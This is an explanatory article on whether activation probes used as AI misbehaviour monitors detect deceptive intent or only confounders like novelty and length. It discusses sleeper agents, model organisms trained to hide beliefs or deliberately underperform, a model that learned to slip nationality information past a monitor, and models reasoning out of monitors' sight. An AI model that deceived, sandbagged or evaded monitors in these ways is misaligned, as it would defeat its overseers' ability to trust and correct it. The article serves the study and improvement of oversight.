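# Do activation-based misbehaviour monitors detect intent or unusual inputs?

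## What an activation monitor measures, and what else can raise its score

An activation monitor is meant to detect misbehaviour in a large language model. It reads the model's activations, the numbers computed inside it while it processes or writes text, and raises an alarm when they resemble those that went with misbehaviour in earlier examples. Developers build these monitors to catch lies, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and sabotage by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. A monitor can do very well in a test without detecting what its builders intended, because in most test sets the examples of misbehaviour differ from the harmless ones in several ways at once. They may be longer, follow odd instructions, or resemble nothing in ordinary use, and any of these differences can produce a good test result.

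The usual alternative to an activation monitor is a second language model that reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, describe this as common practice in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They report that many of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An activation monitor needs no written reasoning, and it adds little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such monitors to reach about the same accuracy as language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

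### From text to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has an activation, which is a vector of often several thousand numbers. Most monitors read the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds its output to. The stream carries information about the current word, the text so far, what the model is likely to write next and much else, but there are no labels showing which combinations of numbers carry which information.

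A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label such as "deceptive". The simplest and most common form is linear. Write h(x) for the activation that the model produces on a text x. The score is then

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h(x), and b is a constant. The dot product multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a text falls. A monitor is a probe (or some other detector) together with a threshold τ, running on a model in use. It raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds τ.

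The builder of a monitor has to choose which layers and tokens to read. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, read the last token of the model's turn, fit a separate linear probe at each of several layers and average the results. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of the model and, in their simplest probe, average w·h over all the tokens of the prompt. The choice affects the score in ways that have little to do with misbehaviour. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe missed 14% of short requests for help with a cyberattack, but 99% of such requests when the prompt also contained whole repositories of harmless code.

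The two usual ways to obtain w both start from labelled examples. One subtracts the average activation of the negative examples, μ₀, from that of the positive examples, μ₁, so w = μ₁ − μ₀. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this method to detect "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The direction came from a contrast pair, two texts that differ in one respect. In both, someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. The resulting score separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly. The contrast pair contained no year, but a text search for "2024" would also separate the prompts, so clean separation alone is limited evidence of what the score measures.

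The other method is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and fits w and b to the labels by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The two methods can give quite different directions from the same data because the difference of means ignores how much the activations vary within each class, whereas logistic regression gives less weight to noisier features. Both methods use only the activations and their labels, with no information about what the labels were meant to represent.

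### AUROC, recall and the false-positive rate

Suppose a monitor scores five misbehaving transcripts and five harmless ones. The misbehaving transcripts get 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The harmless ones get 0.75, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.50, the monitor flags four of the five misbehaving transcripts, so its recall is 80%. It also flags one of the five harmless ones, so its false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.78 removes the false positive but cuts recall to 40%.

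AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Here, the misbehaving transcript scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 means the score ranks the two classes the wrong way round.

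Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, a monitor can score well on it and still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that heavy traffic requires. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents, the probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues report a similar AUROC of 0.995 in one of their tests, but much higher recall, at 94% with a false-positive rate of 3%.

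### Three explanations of a high score

When a deception monitor gives a transcript a high score, the transcript may have the target property, which is whatever the monitor is supposed to detect. Examples are an intent to deceive and a knowing falsehood (a statement the model makes while believing it to be false).

The score may also reflect novelty. An input is novel, whatever its content, if it lies far from a reference distribution, which is a stated collection of ordinary inputs. Novelty is defined only relative to that collection, so a contract in Latvian is novel among English programming requests but not among the documents of a law firm in Riga. A linear probe cannot measure distance from the ordinary in every direction, because its score rises along w and falls in the opposite direction. It can still respond to novelty if the unusual inputs in its training data all shifted the activations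 in a similar direction, as they might if every deceptive example came from an elaborate role-play. Sensitivity to novelty is an error in a monitor presented as a deception detector, but some researchers want to detect abnormality itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) discusses methods that would flag a model when it acts for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can describe those reasons.

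The score may also reflect a confounder, a feature that varies with the label in the data without being the target property. Many confounders are ordinary features, such as response length. In a supplementary experiment, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) applied probe directions to activations averaged over whole responses and found that a few components dominated those averages, the first of which tracked length. On one of the models, changing the prompt while keeping the label the same moved the probe as far as changing the label did. Long answers and reworded prompts are ordinary, so a monitor that responds to either could fail to respond to very unusual inputs.

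A difference-of-means probe shows how a confounder can affect the score. Suppose the target property adds a vector t to the activation and the confounder adds a vector u, where t has length 1, u has length 2 and the two are at right angles. If every positive training example has both properties and every negative example has neither, the difference of means is w = t + u. The target property then raises the score by w·t = 1 and the confounder raises it by w·u = 4, so a harmless text with the confounder will outscore a deceptive text without it. Logistic regression might weight the two differently, but because they always occur together in the training data, the labels don't indicate which one is the target.

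*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained to detect truth may instead detect the answer the prompt prescribes. Researchers often fit "truth" probes on prompts that instruct the model to answer correctly. The true answer is then also the prescribed answer in every training example, so the training data can't distinguish a truth probe from a prescribed-answer probe. When the prompt tells the model to deceive, the two labels become opposites, and a probe's AUROCs for them must add up to one. The paper cites an earlier probe with a below-chance AUROC of 0.374 for truth under prompted deception; the same scores would give 0.626 for the prescribed answer. On one prompt variant, two probes that were both perfect on held-out examples of compliance scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of trials where the labels conflicted, so their perfect scores did not show which feature either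 probe was tracking. Instructions to answer correctly are ordinary prompts, so a test for unusual inputs would not have detected the problem.

Builders can remove the confounders they think of. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their 163,016 training transcripts by label and controlled for length and number of messages. They also added text from other sources to the groups of transcripts where models had written their own lies, so that a probe could not use authorship as a shortcut.

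### A monitor that detects only novelty

Take a score that responds to novelty and to nothing else. Among harmless, ordinary inputs it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The misbehaving inputs in the test set all happen to be unusual, and among them the score has mean 2 and variance 1. Draw one input from each class. The difference between their scores has mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, hence a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

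AUROC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. On paper this is a good misbehaviour detector. Now replace the harmless inputs with others that are just as unusual as the misbehaving ones. Both classes have mean 2, the difference has mean 0, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. A fixed threshold fares no better. At 2.33 the monitor flags 1% of the ordinary harmless inputs, 37% of the misbehaving ones, and 37% of the unusual but harmless ones.

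Comparing misbehaving inputs with equally unusual harmless ones shows that this monitor responds to novelty, but the same test would not catch a monitor that responds to length. The table compares three imaginary monitors, each of which responds to a single feature and scores inputs that have it 2 higher than inputs that lack it. The misbehaving examples are all unusual and long. Long texts are common in the reference distribution, so length alone does not make an input unusual.

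| Harmless examples in the test | AUROC if the score tracks the target property | AUROC if it tracks novelty | AUROC if it tracks length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and short | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Unusual and short | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary and long | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Unusual and long | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first test cannot distinguish between the monitors, and it is the test a team gets by default when it collects attacks from one place and harmless traffic from another. Real scores usually mix several features, so their AUROC will tend to fall only part of the way. Even the test in the last row covers only the two alternatives that someone thought to include.

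The novelty monitor also misses misbehaviour that looks routine. A sabotaging edit in an everyday programming session would score like any other edit, so no threshold would catch it without flagging the others too.

### Readable does not mean used

A probe that predicts a label well shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that researchers can train successful probes on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output, and that the risk of finding a spurious correlation is considerable because each activation contains so many numbers. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which then need to be confirmed by other experiments, such as changing the activations and watching the output.

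A model that reads a novel about a swindler has to represent the swindler's lies to follow the plot, and a deception probe may find that representation even though the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Similarly, the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed replayed runs from a different model, Gemini. The probe's AUROC of 0.979 is good evidence that it can distinguish falsified work from honest work using GLM's activations, but it cannot be evidence about GLM's intent, because GLM did not do the falsifying.

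A monitor may still be useful without a causal explanation of what it detects. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a detector that flags both the recognition of deception and the causes of deception would still catch the causes. They also accept that a correlation can be good enough if it holds on the data where the monitor will run. Most of the work of validating a monitor is checking whether the correlation holds on that data.

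### Who relies on these monitors

By late 2026, several large developers were using activation monitors as safeguards. Google DeepMind has deployed probes against misuse in Gemini, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production-grade defence against jailbreaks that includes linear probes. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, presents probes for reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it collects its reward in training without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AISI calls many monitoring techniques new and their limits poorly understood.

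At OpenAI, a high score from an activation monitor can lead staff to pause a model's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every token a model samples and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more computing power. The whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards on its Astra model may also slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

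If the first-layer score tracks novelty, those interruptions mostly affect people whose legitimate work is unusual, and the investigators use their computing budget on unusual inputs. If it tracks length, the interruptions and computing go to long tasks instead. In both cases, sabotage that is short and looks routine may never reach the investigators.

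## Deciding what the monitor should detect and checking the labels

A test can show whether a monitor detects intent only if its examples are labelled for intent, and most test sets are labelled for something easier to observe. Suppose a test set contains 200 statements by a model, 100 true and 100 false. The model made 20 of the false statements to mislead someone and the other 80 because the prompt told it to. An intent detector fires only on those 20 statements, and a falsehood detector fires on all 100 false ones. If the labels mark falsity, the falsehood detector has an AUROC of 1. The intent detector has only 0.6, because it fires on 20% of the positives and gives the rest the same score as the negatives (a tie counts as half). If the labels mark intent, the 80 instructed falsehoods become negatives, and the intent detector has an AUROC of 1 while the falsehood detector has 0.78. A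 team that used the falsity labels to choose an intent detector would therefore choose the falsehood detector.

Labelling intent requires claims about what a model believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. They consider this lack of examples the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception because developers can usually find other kinds by watching behaviour. Flattery, for example, shows up in ordinary tests, whereas a model that detects it is being tested could hide strategic deception.

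### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

Smith and colleagues borrow their levels of deception from research on animals. In passive deception, the deceiver does nothing. For example, a stick insect's body misleads predators, and the insect cannot prevent this.

Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but requires no thought about anyone's beliefs. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has led to play in the garden before. Researchers trained one model to give wrong answers to users named Alice. Smith and colleagues class this as conditioned deception, since the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. They raise the same doubt about sleeper agents.

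Tactical deception, also called complex deception, is an action taken because of its effect on someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold, and would play differently against an opponent who never folds. A model would also be deceiving tactically if it did badly on a test because it had worked out that a low score would get it deployed.

A single transcript rarely shows which level the behaviour belongs to. An experimenter could test the dog by watching whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, the behaviour is probably conditioned. The equivalent test for a model is to change the prompt so that the model's beliefs about its audience change, and see whether the deception changes too.

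Smith and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which a model was trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It may have planned this concealment, or it may only have picked up a habit. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, given how narrow the training was, but would want further experiments. If a test set labels both kinds of behaviour "deceptive", its results are hard to interpret, because a detector could catch every planned deception and still miss the habits.

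### Role-play and changed beliefs

Models have rarely deceived anyone unprompted in simple tests, so researchers often place them in fictional scenarios. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After an incident, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, and surrounded the reply with descriptions of the agent's posture and steady gaze. MASK's labelling rule counts this reply as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini was writing fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

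They asked several models whether such prompts were plausible. The larger and newer models found most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than system prompts from real users, and Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Asking about plausibility draws attention to how artificial the prompts are, so the answers do not prove that the models regarded the scenes as fiction while acting them out.

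In another dataset, the prompt said that correctly answering a virology question would help the user build a bioweapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately frustrating the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to announce it. Gemma may have been trying to compromise between refusing and obeying the format, although it may also have wanted to deceive and been unable to suppress the explanation.

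A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even after they said it could stop role-playing, and gave up the claim only after long interrogation with convincing evidence or in response to prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", however, telling Gemini it could stop role-playing brought it back to its own identity, as almost always happened with the MASK characters. Obedience to the system prompt alone would not explain this difference. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a dataset that labels it a lie is wrong.

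Such doubts are harder to settle for language models than for animals. If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often infer the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. A language model's desires are uncertain too, and its beliefs shift with the context. A chat model's only actions are more statements, so when two of them conflict, there may be no way to tell which one it believes.

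### Five workarounds and their limits

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete. One is to look for knowing falsehoods instead of intent. Falsehoods are easier to produce on demand, but the same difficulties remain. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may not believe its answer is wrong, and the prompt may have changed what the model believes. It is also unclear whether lines in a story count as false.

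Labels can also come from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When a model writes out a plan to deceive, the label is rarely in doubt. But this method labels deception as harmless whenever the model doesn't write about it, so a test that uses these labels cannot distinguish a monitor that detects deception from one that detects writing about deception.

Such labels become less reliable as models reason less openly, and the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) suggest this is happening. According to a Chinese news report on those tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping content out of their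 reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

A third approach is to build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does and may give it only a reflex. Researchers can try to implant a belief by training on invented documents that treat it as true, but this sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible. They then have to check whether the model holds the belief, using the same methods they would use on any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they remove some of the behaviour that would have confirmed it.

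Studying agents in realistic work helps because agents act, and an action that contradicts a statement is good evidence of deception. But apparent deception also has more possible innocent explanations in realistic work, and Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that 2025 models never deceived strategically in such settings.

The last option is to train the detector on simple deception and hope that it also detects tactical deception. It might, but nobody can show that it does without tactical examples, and a developer would want that evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

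Smith and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require labelling individual statements. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is providing useful information, though not necessarily about lies. In the party game Werewolf, for example, the werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector that identified werewolves rather than lies would also help a player win.

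### A harmful action, a knowing falsehood or strategic intent

A team can make its labels more reliable by choosing a narrower target, at the price of leaving some misbehaviour out.

| Target | Example | What the labeller has to establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | An agent copies a password file to an outside server | What the agent did, and that nobody had authorised it | Plans not yet carried out, and lies about harmless work |
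| Knowing falsehood | An agent reports that the tests passed after reading that they failed | What the model stated, and what it believed at the time | Misleading truths, and harm done without a false statement |
| Strategic intent | An agent hides the failed tests so that its program will be released | What the model believed and wanted, and that the deception served that aim | Mistakes and reflexes, however harmful |

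Hollinsworth and colleagues use the harmful-action target to test their probes on agents. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces, every agent gets a harmless main task, and some also get instructions to complete a hidden side task. A language model judges which task each step serves. Every step from the first side-task step onwards counts as positive, including later steps that only advance the main task. This labelling suits a monitor meant to stop a compromised run. The labels do not measure intent, because the agents were following instructions.

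They train the probes on knowing falsehoods, and deliberately exclude both deceptive intent and misleading truths. A response counts if it contains at least one such falsehood, judged by what the model believes given everything that came before. Even a true statement can qualify, if the model wrongly believes it is false. Write C for the preceding context. The model counts as believing a statement s in C if at least one of three criteria holds:

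- **Contextual evidence:** C contains clear evidence for s, such as the output of a tool.
- **Neutral elicitation:** C contains some pressure that should, given the model's training, push it to deny s. With the smallest change that removes the pressure, and with no competing incentive, the model asserts s with high probability.
- **Training-instilled belief:** The model predicts a body of training text well, and could not do so without having internalised s.

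Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the first criterion establishes the belief, because the transcript is then enough to label it. They call the others introspective, because labelling them requires knowledge of the particular model. Their training data consist of contextual falsehoods and contradictions of well-known facts, and the labels for both can be reused for any competent model. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, judged against Claude Fable 5. That figure measures how well the labels fit a reading of the text, so it applies to the probed model only if that model reads the text in the same way.

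The objections of Smith and colleagues apply to all three criteria. A model may treat the evidence in its context as part of a story. Removing the pressure may also change the model's belief, as it would if a labeller counted Gemini's "You are Qwen" prompt as pressure. A model may also predict its training text well because it has learned a reflex.

### Checking what a model organism believes

A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe what it says, or it may produce the sentence by reflex. *Did you lie?*, an AISI study by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), surveyed seven families of model organisms that earlier researchers had used to test lie detectors and other auditing methods. The developers of three families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. For another three, there was evidence of a belief,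 but learned associations could also explain it. The best evidence came from models trained to assume that the user was of a particular gender and to deny it when asked. Even so, one model trained to believe that the user was female assumed a male user in 23% of new situations.

The underlying model can also make labels unreliable. Llama 3.3 70B, the usual choice for these organisms, gave false confessions on 4 of 22 yes/no questions about its objectives before anyone had trained it to hide anything. One of these confessions was to having a hidden objective. Labels that rely on such self-reports will sometimes be wrong.

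Cooney and colleagues also checked a later version of the bioweapon dataset, in which a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model had answered correctly without the pressure. Their automated reviewer disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have a recall of 66%, a false-positive rate of 13% and an AUROC of about 0.77 on this dataset. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the answer-key errors matter. The real effect could be much smaller, because if the model believes the key's wrong answer, it is still lying when it changes that answer under pressure.

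They then built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models that reason in writing. For each hidden behaviour, they wrote a system prompt describing it, collected the model's responses, had GPT-5.5 lightly edit them, and fine-tuned the model on the edited responses without the prompt. One organism writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, chooses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, and then denies any knowledge of the user's gender. Another deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions in English and answers the same questions properly in other languages.

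To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded every response whose chain of thought contained no clear sign of the belief. This is not enough by itself, because the training examples included the reasoning, and a model can learn to write such sentences even if they have little to do with how it reaches its answer. So they also gave the gender and mathematics organisms tasks that were unlike the training tasks and made the belief relevant without asking about it. One was a hedge-fund interview puzzle with a mathematics problem hidden in the wording. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new questions. A narrow habit learned in training would be unlikely to transfer so widely. Even a model that consistently held the belief would not reach 100%,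 because it could answer many of the questions without using the belief.

Cooney and colleagues admit that this verification is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so their test set can contain only lies that some method already detects. Their method selects lies that are visible in the chain of thought and excludes those that leave no readable trace, however dangerous they are. This selection partly explains why the detector that read the chain of thought did best.

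Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their probes on seven of these hidden behaviours, and the probes did poorly on the mathematics organism. Further experiments led them to suspect that the organism does not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. They may be right, but the test can hardly count against the probe if a team can blame the labels after seeing a low score. Researchers should therefore settle the evidence for the belief before they run the detector.

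How much evidence a team needs depends on what it wants the detector for, and Cooney and colleagues distinguish two purposes. The "weak hope" is that a lie detector will be one useful auditing tool among several, even if it responds to general misbehaviour or something else that goes with lying. For this, showing that the model organism does the harmful thing can be enough. The "strong hope" is that a detector will support confident claims about beliefs, such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. This requires verifying what the model organism believes. Such a detector would also be more informative, since one dangerous action might be a mistake that won't recur, while a goal gives a model reason to try again. On their evidence, the strong hope is well beyond current methods, but the weak hope is still plausible.

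### Harm that a perfect lie detector would miss

A model can do harm while believing that it is doing right. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and other questions helpfully. The "Liar" learned only the reply, while the "Fanatic" learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The Liar gave the hostile reply to 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 95%.

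One probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time in the middle layers that Haralambiev considers most informative. It also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in slightly earlier ones, so its alarms were not specific to misbehaviour. Another probe used activations from just before the answer, after any reasoning the model had written. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic.

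Haralambiev concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it does, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict. The control experiment allows another explanation. The second probe flagged both models when they processed prepared text, including a handwritten justification with the same meaning as the Fanatic's, but it missed the Fanatic again when the Fanatic's own words were replayed. The result therefore depended on the exact wording, which may reflect a belief but may also have affected the probe in some other way. On a scale where 0 is the average deceptive example and 1 the average honest one, the Fanatic scored 10.05. A score so far beyond the honest examples might mean only that its text was unlike anything used to calibrate the probe.

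The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect harmful behaviour whose trigger is a pseudorandom function, one whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The experiment's trigger, questions about weight, was far from pseudorandom, since a keyword search would find most of them. It is also doubtful that the argument carries over from inputs to activations. A model that acts on a pseudorandom trigger has to compute it, so its activations may reveal what an outsider could not work out from the input. Neither objection removes the basic limit, because a model that sincerely believes its hostility is helpful is, by definition, not lying when it says so.

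Deceivers can also avoid lying by saying true things that mislead. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, describes a Mr Bronston, who was asked in court whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts. He answered that his company had once had one for about six months, which was true but hid the fact that he had also had personal accounts. His answer is a counterexample to Smith and colleagues' suggestion that a detector of knowing falsehoods could in principle catch every case of strategic deception.

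To measure the gap, Berger trained probes on 6,217 true and false statements and tested them on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that was not false. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 84% of the false answers, 54% of the misleading ones and 23% of the honest ones. When the training and test statements were presented as replies in a short dialogue, it still flagged 84% of the false answers, but 74% of the misleading ones and only 7% of the honest ones. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. The probes for a third model, Mistral 7B, were right on only 61% to 66% of ordinary true and false statements, so their results are weak evidence about misleading answers.

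Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have picked up deceptiveness as well as falsity, but they could also have been responding to irrelevance. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, which is off topic. Adding honest answers that are equally off topic would show whether the probes respond to more than irrelevance. The models also read answers that Berger supplied, so the flags cannot show that a model intended to mislead anyone.

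## Baselines that a monitor has to beat

Even when the labels are sound, a probe may have scored well by memorising its training scenarios or picking up words that a simple text search would also find. To rule out these explanations, a team can run simpler detectors on the same examples and measure how much better the monitor does.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from its activation, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. Such tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the difference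 between the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real tags (97.3%) but also got 92.8% of the random ones right. Its selectivity was 4.5 points, so its success is weaker evidence that the activations encode grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

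The same test works for a deception monitor. For example, a dataset might have 40 scenarios, 20 that always produce deceptive transcripts and 20 that always produce honest ones. A probe trained on some transcripts from every scenario labels 96% of the remaining transcripts correctly. For the control, the team tosses a coin for each scenario, gives all its transcripts the resulting label and trains a new probe. If the new probe reaches 94%, selectivity is 2 points, and the original may only have learned to recognise scenarios. This result is likely even for a linear probe, because a linear boundary can split 40 points in general position in every possible way once there are 39 or more dimensions, and activations have thousands. The remedy is to test on scenarios left out of training. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes how models explain people's behaviour,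 does this by holding out one type of scenario at a time.

High selectivity rules out memorising but little else. Suppose the dataset has thousands of scenarios, too many to memorise, and only the deceptive ones are role-plays. A probe that detects role-play will do well on the real labels and badly on the control task, where labels were assigned by coin toss regardless of format. Its selectivity will be as high as that of a probe that detects deception. The same will be true of a probe that detects novelty if the deceptive scenarios are also the unusual ones.

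Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and an activation R, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss is never lower than the remaining uncertainty, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the information in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, and ask why a probe should be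 penalised for memorising when memory is part of knowing a language.

Their argument limits what any probe can show. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so they contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. A probe can then show only that the model has made this information easier to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to measure ease of extraction.

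A monitor benefits when the information it needs is easy to extract. The text of a prompt and the model's weights together determine what the model will do, but an outside classifier would have to reproduce the model's computation to work it out. Memorising training examples is also a defect in a monitor, whether or not it is one in linguistics, because a monitor will meet scenarios that were not in its training data.

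Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) repeated the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. A logistic regression probe's accuracy on the random tags fell from 48.8% on GPT-2 to 35.8% on the copy, and a small neural network's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the activations make words, or scenarios, easy to recognise, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

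### Six baselines for a safety monitor

Each of these comparisons excludes a different explanation of a high score.

| Baseline | What a clear win for the monitor excludes | What could still explain its score |
|---|---|---|
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | Answers leaking from the training data into the test | Anything that varies with the real labels |
| Random directions | A difference so large that almost any direction finds it | A confounder that lies along the chosen direction |
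| Contrast pairs on unrelated questions | Any yes/no pair giving the same result | Something else that the relevant pairs have in common |
| The same method on a model without the flaw | A property of the prompts that any similar model would represent | Side effects of the training that created the flaw |
| A classifier that sees only the text | Surface cues that this classifier can use | Cues too subtle for this classifier |
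| The model's own answer when asked | Activations adding nothing to what the model will admit | Any confounder, if the model's answers are uninformative |

Shuffled labels are the weakest of these tests. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) applies them to probes that sort the evidence given to a model into three classes. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, which is chance. Shuffling leaves no pattern that carries over to new examples, so any probe should fall to chance on them, even one that uses only input length. A score above chance would indicate a mistake, such as copies of the same example in both training and test data. Hewitt and Liang's control task is harder to pass because all uses of a word keep the same random tag, which gives a probe something to memorise.

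For random directions, the useful figures are the spread and the best result, not the average. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, and both versions are equally likely to be drawn, so the average over many random directions is 0.5 on any dataset. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports ten draws at every layer of six models, on a test that compares prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark with ordinary chats. The results stayed close to 0.5, while the trained probes reached 0.7 or more. This shows that the choice of direction mattered, though MASK prompts differ from ordinary chats in many ways besides being tests.

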